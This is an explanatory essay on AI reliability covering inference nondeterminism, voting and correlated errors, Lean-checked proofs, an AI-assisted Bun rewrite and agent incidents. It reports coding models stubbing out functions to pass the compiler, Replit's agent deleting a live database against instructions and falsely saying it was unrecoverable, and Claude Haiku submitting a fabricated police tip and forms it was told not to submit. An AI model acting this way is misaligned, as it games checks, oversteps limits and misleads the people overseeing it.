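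The researchers acknowledge several other limits. They used only two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do, and tried only one set of supporting software on each. They relied on another AI model to judge the rule-breaking, and their choice of measures and weights is partly subjective. The newest models in the study, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. So the study is good evidence that accuracy can rise without much gain in consistency, but weaker evidence about how consistent a particular product is today.

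Inconsistency matters less when a person checks an agent's output before it takes effect. A programmer who reviews every change can get good use from an agent that unpredictably fails a tenth of its tasks, but the same agent would be unacceptable if it issued refunds without review. Rabanser and colleagues therefore want reliability requirements to rise with an agent's independence, and suggest that organisations require a minimum consistency score before moving an agent out of a trial.

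### Why identical inputs give different outputs

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely one, so the same question should produce the same answer every time, but in practice it often doesn't.

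Horace He explained the main reason for inconsistent results in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025. It begins with rounding. Computers store most of the numbers in a model with a limited number of digits, so adding them in a different order can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits would round 1,004 to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice would leave 1,000. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 8, then 1,008, which it would round to 1,010.

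He shows that when a language model runs, the order in which numbers are added depends mostly on how many other people are using the service. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and its software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes because that is faster. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can decide between them, and everything the model writes afterwards may follow from that token. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because a graphics chip does thousands of calculations at once and some finish before others by chance. He finds that this is mostly wrong for language models, since the same multiplication repeated a thousand times on the same chip gives exactly the same result.

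To show the effect, He asked a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

The fix is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, however, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the better version of the fix, compared with 26 seconds with the ordinary software. Thinking Machines had made little effort to speed it up, so the gap could probably shrink. This is a clean engineering fix, and companies are free to adopt it. But a customer who sees only one answer at a time will rarely notice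 whether a company has done so, which gives the company little reason to pay for slower servers.

Repeatable answers would help people test systems and investigate failures, because an engineer could reproduce exactly what went wrong. But a repeatable answer can still be false, and the fix doesn't ensure that a customer who rephrases a question gets the same answer. It also doesn't remove the random choice of tokens at higher temperatures. That randomness may account for some of the inconsistency that Rabanser and colleagues measured, because they couldn't set the temperature to zero for reasoning models.

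### Voting among unreliable parts

Engineers can use the variation instead of removing it. In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann published a paper on building reliable machines from unreliable components. One of his basic methods was to make three copies of a part and let the majority decide. If each copy is wrong 10% of the time, and the copies fail independently, the majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. More copies reduce the errors further. But if each copy is wrong 60% of the time, voting raises the error rate to about 65%.

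With a language model, the copies can be repeated runs. The user asks the same question several times and takes the most common answer. This works only if the runs can differ, because repeating the question adds nothing if the model always gives the same answer.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) is the most impressive demonstration so far. Most of the team worked at the AI laboratory of Cognizant, an IT company. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Earlier research had found that leading models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but that their success rate fell to zero as more were added. This is what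 one would expect if each move carries a small risk of error. A model that gets 99% of moves right makes its first mistake after about 100 moves on average.

Meyerson and colleagues cut the puzzle into single moves. Each call to the model received the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one. The model replied with its move and the resulting position, which the system passed to the next call. The system asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it was *k* votes ahead of every other. It also threw out very long or badly formatted replies because they were more likely to be wrong.

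How large does the lead need to be? Suppose that each vote is right with probability *p*. As a worst case, suppose also that all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. When the right answer wins, it has collected *k* more votes than the wrong one, so if there were *n* wrong votes there were *n* + *k* right ones. A particular sequence of such votes has probability

*p*^(*n*+*k*) × (1 − *p*)^*n*.

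Now swap every right vote in the sequence for a wrong one, and every wrong vote for a right one. The wrong answer then wins, and the new sequence has probability

*p*^*n* × (1 − *p*)^(*n*+*k*).

Dividing the first by the second gives (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k*, whatever *n* is. Every sequence that the right answer wins has exactly one mirror image that it loses, so its total chance of winning is also (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times its chance of losing. The two chances add up to 1, which gives

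chance that a step is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

Raising this to the power of the number of steps gives the chance that the whole run is free of errors. For *p* = 0.99 and the 20-disk puzzle, the results are as follows:

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Expected wrong steps | Chance of a run with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | about 10,500 | practically zero |
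| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Each additional vote in the lead makes errors about 99 times rarer, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. A lead of four takes just over four votes per step on average, because the votes nearly always agree. In the earlier notation of costs and harms, *c* roughly quadruples, and a task that would almost certainly have failed becomes almost certain to succeed.

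For the real run, the team chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. It made roughly one error in a thousand steps, so a lead of three was enough. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. The team estimated that more advanced reasoning models would have cost thousands of dollars more.

The obvious objections are that a short ordinary program can solve the puzzle perfectly and that the researchers gave the model the strategy. They reply that they wanted to test whether a model can carry out a long plan, separately from whether it can think of one. That seems fair, and the experiment settles the narrower question by showing that a small chance of error at each step does not by itself mean a long task will fail.

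The calculation also depends on votes failing independently. They appeared to do so in a trial on 10,000 random steps, where two separate runs had no errors in common, but the assumption held only roughly in the full run. Most steps needed only three votes, but step 10,241 took 18. The wrong replies that Meyerson and colleagues print for this step show that the model read a stack upside down. It treated disk 14, at the bottom, as the top disk and moved disk 13 onto the stack, which the rules forbid. Two wrong answers contained this same illegal move and counted as different only because they recorded the new position differently. Across the whole puzzle, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict, especially when the system accepted long or badly formatted replies. The right answer still won every time, but the team warns that a single step with an unusually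 high error rate can ruin the result of a long task.

### When the voters make the same mistake

Taking the majority answer from repeated runs corrects fewer errors when those errors are not independent, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that a chatbot faces 100 factual questions. On 90 of them it is right 95% of the time, and its errors are random. The other ten concern a popular myth, which it repeats 90% of the time. A single run will contain about 13.5 errors. The majority answer from five runs will be wrong on about ten questions, whereas somebody who knew only the single-run figure and assumed independence would expect about two. Voting removes nearly all of the random errors but almost none of those about the myth. A hundred runs would do no better, and the remaining errors would look more trustworthy because a large majority of runs would agree on them.

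Kalai and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment on GPT-5. The model still got 14% of questions wrong after answering twice, and in all of these cases it had marked its two answers as agreeing. Disagreement between runs is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is true.

Shared mistakes are a form of common-cause failure, like the loss of every copy of a hospital's records to one hurricane. Software engineers argued about shared mistakes long before language models existed. By the 1980s, some were applying von Neumann's approach to programs by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions at once, and taking the majority result. Airbus already used two separately written programs to control some wing surfaces on one of its aircraft. Engineers hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes.

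Knight and Leveson tested that hope in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. (Nancy Leveson later developed STAMP.) Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

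Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of the cases. But on 1,255 cases, at least two programs failed together. Given their individual failure rates, this would have happened about 126 times if they had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Programs written at different universities also failed together, and some of the shared mistakes were easy ones for intelligent people to make. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these possibilities.

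Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, its designers accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. Knight and Leveson had originally concluded only that a set of versions could be less reliable than the theory predicts, though it might still be worth having, and that their result might not extend to other programs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment could justify the assumption of independence for very reliable systems. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they should fail together about once in 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, which is too long to test.

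Language models have made it very cheap to produce separate versions of a program, so researchers have returned to the question. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents instead of students, using the same missile specification, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 opening tests. On a million random cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs shared one mistake in geometry. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

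Voting still reduced failures on average. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and found that the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. They consider this strong evidence that voting is useful in practice. However, one program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and any two better programs can outvote it. The groups that failed at all did so about 416 times on average, very close to the worst group's 419, because at least two members had usually made the same mistake. Voting therefore offered good protection against one bad program but almost no protection against a shared misunderstanding. A specification that spelled out the geometry, or a test aimed at it, would have helped those groups more than additional voters.

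Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found similar results in a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems in five languages. Voting within groups of five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and the figure fell below 30% when one model wrote all the programs. Using different models helped much more than changing the language or the wording of the request.

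Mixing models has limits too, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a second set, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company were more likely to choose the same wrong answer. More surprisingly, so were more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

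Random choice is a rather low baseline for shared errors, because a well-written question has one wrong answer that is more tempting than the others, and people would cluster on it too. Answer keys also contain mistakes, as the airline tasks showed, and when the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly appear to share an error. This could explain part of the pattern among the most accurate models. The reason for a shared error makes no difference to voting, though, because if every model chooses the most tempting wrong answer, a vote will select it.

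The same weakness affects models that check other models. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it scored weaker models too high, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The bias was often worst for models from the same company. A developer that has one of its models check another may therefore overestimate how well the check works.

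Shared errors can also concentrate harm on the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms chose independently at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead ranked the applicants with a randomly picked language model, about 20% got none. Good recruiters would no doubt also have rejected some of those people as unsuited to the job. But applying elsewhere won't help someone whom the models misjudge for the same bad reason.

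### Which real tasks split like the puzzle?

The Towers of Hanoi is almost perfectly suited to voting because the strategy is known, the number of steps is fixed, and a short list of numbers describes everything the next step needs. The model is more likely to give the right move than any particular wrong one, and a computer can tell at once whether two replies match. Meyerson and colleagues point out that it is an open question which important tasks can be divided this way.

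Some office work comes fairly close. Suppose an insurer wants to know which of a million old claims mention water damage. Each claim is a separate task with a yes or no answer, and a mistake in one does not affect the others. Repeated runs would remove many careless errors. But if the instructions don't say whether a burst pipe or a damp wall counts, the model may choose the same wrong reading nearly every time. Similarly, Ron and colleagues traced many of the missile programs' shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

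A legal opinion or a business plan is much harder to divide into steps. Two good drafts will hardly ever match word for word, so something, often another model, has to judge whether they give the same answer. The most serious mistake may also come at the beginning, in deciding what the steps are. An adviser who has misunderstood the client's problem will solve the wrong one even if every step is flawless. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to work on this by letting models propose ways of dividing a problem and vote on the proposals. In early experiments this let a small model multiply five-digit numbers perfectly, although multiplication has an agreed method and a single right answer.

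Voting also costs more when the steps are larger. A model that is right 99% of the time on one decision gets all of a chain of 100 decisions right only about 37% of the time. Voting on whole chains therefore takes far more attempts than voting on each decision, and the number needed grows exponentially with the length of the chain. If a company can't identify the small steps, it loses most of the savings that made voting attractive.

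When voters share the same errors, it helps to make them differ by more than chance. A developer can use other companies' models or, as Meyerson and colleagues suggest, reword the question for each vote. The models' sensitivity to wording annoys customers, but it is useful here because an error that depends on one phrasing may disappear under another. A voter that looks up the claim in a database is better still, since it doesn't depend on what the models learned in training. The voters should also work separately, because agents that see one another's work may copy errors or even cheating.

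A deployer can tell whether repeated runs have helped only by comparing the votes with known correct answers, and it must repeat the comparison whenever the system changes. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, stress that evidence gathered on one configuration may no longer hold once a developer changes the model, the prompt or a tool. They also warn that agents built on the same model tend to fail together, so engineers can't simply multiply their failure rates. A deployer that skips these measurements will still see its runs agree most of the time, but it can't tell from the agreement alone how many of the answers are shared mistakes.

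## Mathematical proofs and code that a machine can check

A vote among models fails when the models share a mistake. Mathematicians can use Lean, a program that checks proofs without relying on any model's judgement. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results by an unreleased model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the most famous open problems in theoretical computer science. The next day the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently nobody had understood the proof yet, but that he was "pretty sure" it was valid because it came with a certificate from Lean.

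Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof, Researchers Raced* (2026) describes it roughly as saying that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even when a poor approximation is acceptable. For example, a puzzle might have a thousand unknowns, each a whole number from 0 to 100, and a long list of requirements such as "*y* is 3 more than *x*", where counting starts again at 0 after 100. Each value of *x* allows only one value of *y*, which is why the game is called "unique". If all the requirements can hold together, the puzzle is easy to solve by trying each value for one unknown and using the requirements to work out the others.

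The problem may become much harder when the list contains a few contradictions. Suppose 99% of the requirements in one list can hold together, but no more than 1% in another can. Under the conjecture, if the unknowns can take enough different values, telling the two lists apart is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The conjecture also covers any percentages closer to 100 and 0.

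### How Lean accepts a proof

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013, is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs as code. A small program at its core, the kernel, checks every step of a proof against the definitions and earlier steps. According to *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026), a proof that passes is guaranteed to establish its statement, without anyone having to read the proof.

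Lean's mathematics library defines an even number as one that equals *m* + *m* for some whole number *m*. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a user writes the numbers as *m* + *m* and *n* + *n*, then uses the laws of addition to show that their sum equals (*m* + *n*) + (*m* + *n*). Lean's kernel checks each step. If the user tries to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is odd, some step will not follow, and Lean will reject the proof however persuasive the comments beside it are.

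A model's fabrications do no harm when Lean checks the proof. If the model cites a theorem that doesn't exist, Lean finds nothing under that name and stops. If it cites a real theorem that doesn't apply, it cannot prove that the theorem's conditions hold. A human referee might miss a gap in a fluent paragraph, but Lean's kernel checks every step, however well the argument reads.

An author can get around the check in a few ways, all easy to detect. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) notes that an author who lacks a proof can write the word "sorry" in its place and carry on. An author can also add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. One command lists every axiom a theorem relies on. In *Lean-Verified No-Go Theorems for R-Symmetries and Modular Symmetries in 4D GUTs* (2026), a physics paper whose Lean code Claude helped to write, that list contains only the three standard axioms of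 Lean's logic. The kernel could also have a bug, but people can guard against that by running the proof through a second checker, such as Lean4Lean.

Much depends on the checker never passing a bad proof. Suppose only one in a thousand of a model's attempts at some kind of problem is valid. If the model makes 5,000 attempts and Lean checks them, the chance of getting at least one valid proof is over 99%, and Lean rejects all the invalid ones. If the checker is instead a second model that accepts every valid proof but also 5% of the invalid ones, it will accept about 5 valid proofs and 250 invalid ones, so about 98% of the proofs it accepts will be wrong.

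### Does a checker have to know the truth?

Critics argue that hallucination detectors cannot work even in principle. A model states a falsehood because it lacks some piece of knowledge. A detector would need that knowledge to recognise the falsehood, and if it had it, the company might as well ask the detector instead of the model. The detector can't rely on the text alone either, they say, because a false sentence reads just like a true one.

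Lean contained no information about whether the Unique Games Conjecture was true. Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Most people need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 in a minute. Checking is also easier in a unique game. Given a value for every unknown, a simple program can immediately count how many requirements the values meet, but OpenAI's model proved that finding good values is NP-hard.

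The objection is correct about a detector that has only the text and its training to go on, such as a second model asked whether an answer sounds right. It fails when the answer comes with something that a simpler procedure can check. For example, a computer can check a proof step by step, redo a sum, or run a program on inputs whose correct outputs are known.

Many questions people ask chatbots have no such procedure for checking the answer. A register can confirm the date a botanist died if its entry is right, but there may be no register for an obscure botanist. Advice is even harder to check. If a chatbot tells a tenant to sue the landlord, no program can determine whether that was wise, and even the verdict won't show what would have happened if the tenant had negotiated.

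The same critics complain that inspection comes too late and that it is better to prevent defects. That is often a fair objection to checking a chatbot's finished answer, but Lean can check a proof while the model is still working on it. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* describes agents that use Lean's feedback to revise their proofs as they go, so the check also helps the model find a correct proof.

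### What a certificate leaves open

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement means what they intended. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), which includes its own Lean certificates, warns that code can compile while proving something weaker than its author intended, or something about objects that don't exist. For example, Lean will accept a proof that every even prime above 10 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes. A formula that looks familiar may also state something unexpected, because Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for the whole numbers from 0 upwards.

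A certificate may also fail to match the paper that comes with it. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the behaviour of fluids, with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs. So the result stands, but a mathematician who reads the paper to learn why the result is true may be studying an argument that nobody has checked. Lean does not help to check that the two match, as *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) notes about its own formalisation of about 240,000 lines.

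The quantum Yang–Mills proof, which OpenAI announced on 26 October, shows how much work remains after the computer has finished. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe the strong nuclear force and other forces, and its predictions are extremely accurate. Mathematicians wanted a proof that the theory is well defined in four dimensions, which is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The other half, the "mass gap", is still open. Five physicists checked whether about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. They "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

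In their statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, so the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced." The formal theorem that OpenAI offered as a test was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to devise stronger tests, which the proof passed.

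Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work that the construction builds on. Mint traces the techniques to 1980s work by Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University. Edward Witten, who helped write the official description of the problem, told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. A proof checker could not have detected the poor attribution, because attribution does not affect whether a proof is valid.

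Peter Woit of Columbia University disputes the committee's reading in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. He points out that the official description excludes a weak kind of existence proof unless other techniques establish properties of the resulting theory, and he argues that OpenAI's proof is of this kind. The committee is better placed to know what the description requires, since one of its members, Arthur Jaffe, wrote it with Witten. But the dispute is about what the theorem means, so running the code again won't resolve it.

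Lean doesn't check whether a result is new or whether anyone can learn from its proof. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found solutions that other people had already published. Lean would have accepted those proofs too. Dana Moshkovitz, who worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years and is married to Aaronson, told him that the paper seemed written by "someone who's on psychedelics" and that its citations were often irrelevant.

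### Tests as a weaker checker

Most software has no proof of correctness. Programmers rely on tests, each of which runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. Passing gives little evidence of how the program will handle other inputs. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, the missile program that failed more than 10,000 times had passed all its opening tests.

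A large test suite can still support a lot of work. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript software, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had caused a long series of leaks and crashes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. The port took 11 days in May. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and two further copies reviewed each piece of code for faults. Sumner puts the AI bill at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

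Sumner had two mechanical checks, the Rust compiler and Bun's own tests. The compiler found about 16,000 errors in the first full draft. The test suite was written in another language, TypeScript, so it could run unchanged on the new version. On Linux it had 60,624 tests, which made almost 1.4 million comparisons. He merged the port after every test passed on all six platforms, with none deleted or skipped.

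When he told the models to get the code to compile, some replaced the faulty functions with empty ones, which removed the errors but left the functions doing nothing. He changed the instructions so that the reviewers would reject such workarounds, and before merging he checked by hand that the tests were actually running. Someone who skipped part of a proof in Lean would have to leave a "sorry" in its place, but an empty function has no such marker, so only a test that uses it will reveal the problem.

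By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, and his team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. In one case, the original program carried out a necessary action inside an assertion, a line that checks an assumption. Zig runs that action in every version of the program, but the Rust equivalent removes the whole line from the version that users get. The program therefore worked for developers running the debugging version but failed for some users. In another case, a model left a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048, which cut the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded the new limit.

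Nineteen faults is few for a million new lines, and the port also fixed 128 older bugs. But the count was made six weeks before Bun (2026) made the first full release of the Rust version in August, so it includes only faults noticed by then. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025, so Sumner was also describing his employer's model. About 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler cannot give its usual guarantees. Since the merge, his team has fed Bun's parsers 100 billion automatically generated inputs, which led to about 15 further corrections.

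### When the only check is whether somebody complains

Few companies have a test suite as thorough as Bun's. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a more ordinary software company, whose technology chief ordered a doubling of output with AI in June 2025. The study covered 802 developers and almost 200,000 proposed code changes. The average active developer proposed 21 changes a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. In a stricter comparison with colleagues in the same month, AI accounted for an increase of about 50%.

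The share of the company's code changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. If AI had simply produced more bad code, that share would be expected to rise. Developers were also no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change went in. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

It is much weaker evidence that quality held up. A reversal happens only after somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. Each reversal counts the same, whether the change misplaced a button or shut down the service. Faults that lie dormant for a year don't count, and neither does working code that nobody will be able to maintain. He and his colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability. They also found that bug fixes per developer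 grew by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for changes in general, but they couldn't tell whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or new ones made by AI.

Meanwhile, the share of changes that a human colleague reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which the reviewer wrote any comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI review expanded to cover 84% of changes by the end, but AI reviewers may miss the same errors as the models that wrote the code. The trend extends beyond this one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, in public code from 224 organisations, people reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, typically by about 8 percentage points, and that reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen by more than half since early 2024 for both kinds of change.

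### Who gained from the checks

OpenAI published Lean proofs and Sumner ran a million comparisons because they benefited from doing so, not because a law required it. A proof that nobody can follow does little for OpenAI's reputation unless people believe it, and after the Erdős episode they had reason to be sceptical. In its notes on the October release, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on the new Bun since June, so when Bun crashes, Claude Code crashes too. In the notation of costs and harms, *s* is close to 1.

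The cost of checking, *c*, has also fallen. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard began translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 2024, with a multi-year grant from a British public research council. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that Claude completed the project in eleven days, in about 14 million lines. Public funding, as well as the market, therefore helped build this layer. Professional opinion has also played a part. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, a panel of mathematicians set up by OpenAI has recommended that AI companies publish their results with Lean proofs. The panel has no legal power, but OpenAI needs mathematicians to take its results seriously.

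This is good evidence for Huang's view that companies will build layers without new rules, at least where an easy and decisive check exists and the company suffers if it skips it. The incentive was weaker where the harm fell on someone else. Missing credit for earlier work hurts OpenAI much less than it hurts the earlier researchers, and five outside physicists had to point out the omission.

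## AI agents with access to real systems

When a model fails at a proof, Lean rejects the result and only some computing time is lost. An agent with access to a company's database, website or bank account has no such check, so its errors take effect before anyone notices them. A programmer can restore an overwritten file from a saved copy in seconds, but some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

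How much an AI agent's unreliability matters depends on what the agent can access. An agent that takes 500 actions a day and gets one in 10,000 wrong makes an error every 20 days on average. If each error takes five minutes to reverse, the agent is well worth using. If one error in 50 permanently destroys something, the agent's owner will suffer such a loss about once every three years, and a company with 100 of these agents will suffer one about every ten days. Better accuracy would reduce these losses, and so would removing the agent's ability to take irreversible actions.

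### A deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software founders' community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs programs from plain-English instructions. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it ran a command that wiped his live database, which held records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. In the exchange, which Lemkin posted on X, the agent wrote that it had "panicked", but that explanation is also generated text and poor evidence of what went wrong inside the model. The agent also told him that he could not restore the data. This false claim could have done more harm than the deletion if he had believed it, but he tried Replit's restore function and it worked.

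Software companies normally separate the development database, where programmers can break things, from the production database that customers use. Replit's agent could write to both. Only an instruction in the conversation protected the live data, and the agent was able to ignore it. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and within days began to separate the two databases automatically. He also promised a mode in which the agent could discuss changes without making them, and offered Lemkin a refund.

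The immediate harm fell on Lemkin, who lost time and had a bad fright. But his large audience included potential Replit customers, and much of the harm reached the company through bad publicity. Replit fixed the fault quickly without a regulator stepping in. However, the kind of safeguard it added had existed for decades, and Replit had been selling the product without it.

### Amazon's outages

Amazon and the press disagree about how much AI was to blame for the company's recent failures. The first dispute was over a December 2025 outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. The Financial Times reported that Kiro, an AWS coding agent, had decided to "delete and re-create" the environment it was working on, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. In a correction on 20 February 2026, Amazon blamed user error, saying that a role was misconfigured,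 meaning someone had set its access permissions wrongly. It said the outage affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. According to LeadDev, Amazon explained that the agent had broader permissions than the engineers expected.

In early March, Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in a week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document that listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months. Somebody deleted that reference before managers were due to discuss it, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. On 11 March Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed bad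 advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems had let the mistake spread further than it should have.

These corrections do less to clear AI than Amazon seems to think. Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, a hostile but well-informed commentary, points out that an AI tool that reads stale documents and misleads an engineer has still contributed to an outage. Amazon has a point about the remedy, though. A tired employee could have misused the same permissions or trusted the same wiki page, and both incidents lacked a limit on how much damage one mistaken change could do.

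The repairs consisted mostly of human review. After the December outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. Fortune (2026) recounts a Financial Times report that junior engineers would also need a senior colleague to approve their AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denies introducing this rule. NDTV, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, during which engineers must document each change and get two reviews before releasing it. The reset seems to cover all changes, not just AI-assisted ones, so it is consistent with Amazon's denial.

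Reviewers can miss things too, as Amazon security executive Eric Brandwine has argued. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, he compares them to emergency room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but to fewer after weeks of false ones. An engineer who has approved 200 harmless changes may barely read the next one. Still, Amazon has good reason to find out whether the reviews work. Shoppers and independent sellers lost an afternoon, but Amazon also lost sales when people couldn't place orders, and it ordered the extra reviews without a government telling it to.

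### A false tip to the police

On the night of 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the message, which the model wrote as if it were a witness who recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. But the page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

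This was an ordinary confabulation. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and thinks the model was producing sample content with no intent to deceive. The same sentence would have harmed nobody in a chat window, but here it went to a police department as evidence about a real death.

Anthropic's instructions told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but didn't mention forms. A clearer instruction might not have been enough. In another test, the same model was told to stop before the final submission but submitted the form several times, apparently because it treated the submission page as a step before one more confirmation page. The test needed a barrier between it and the live internet, or at least software that blocked submissions, and had neither.

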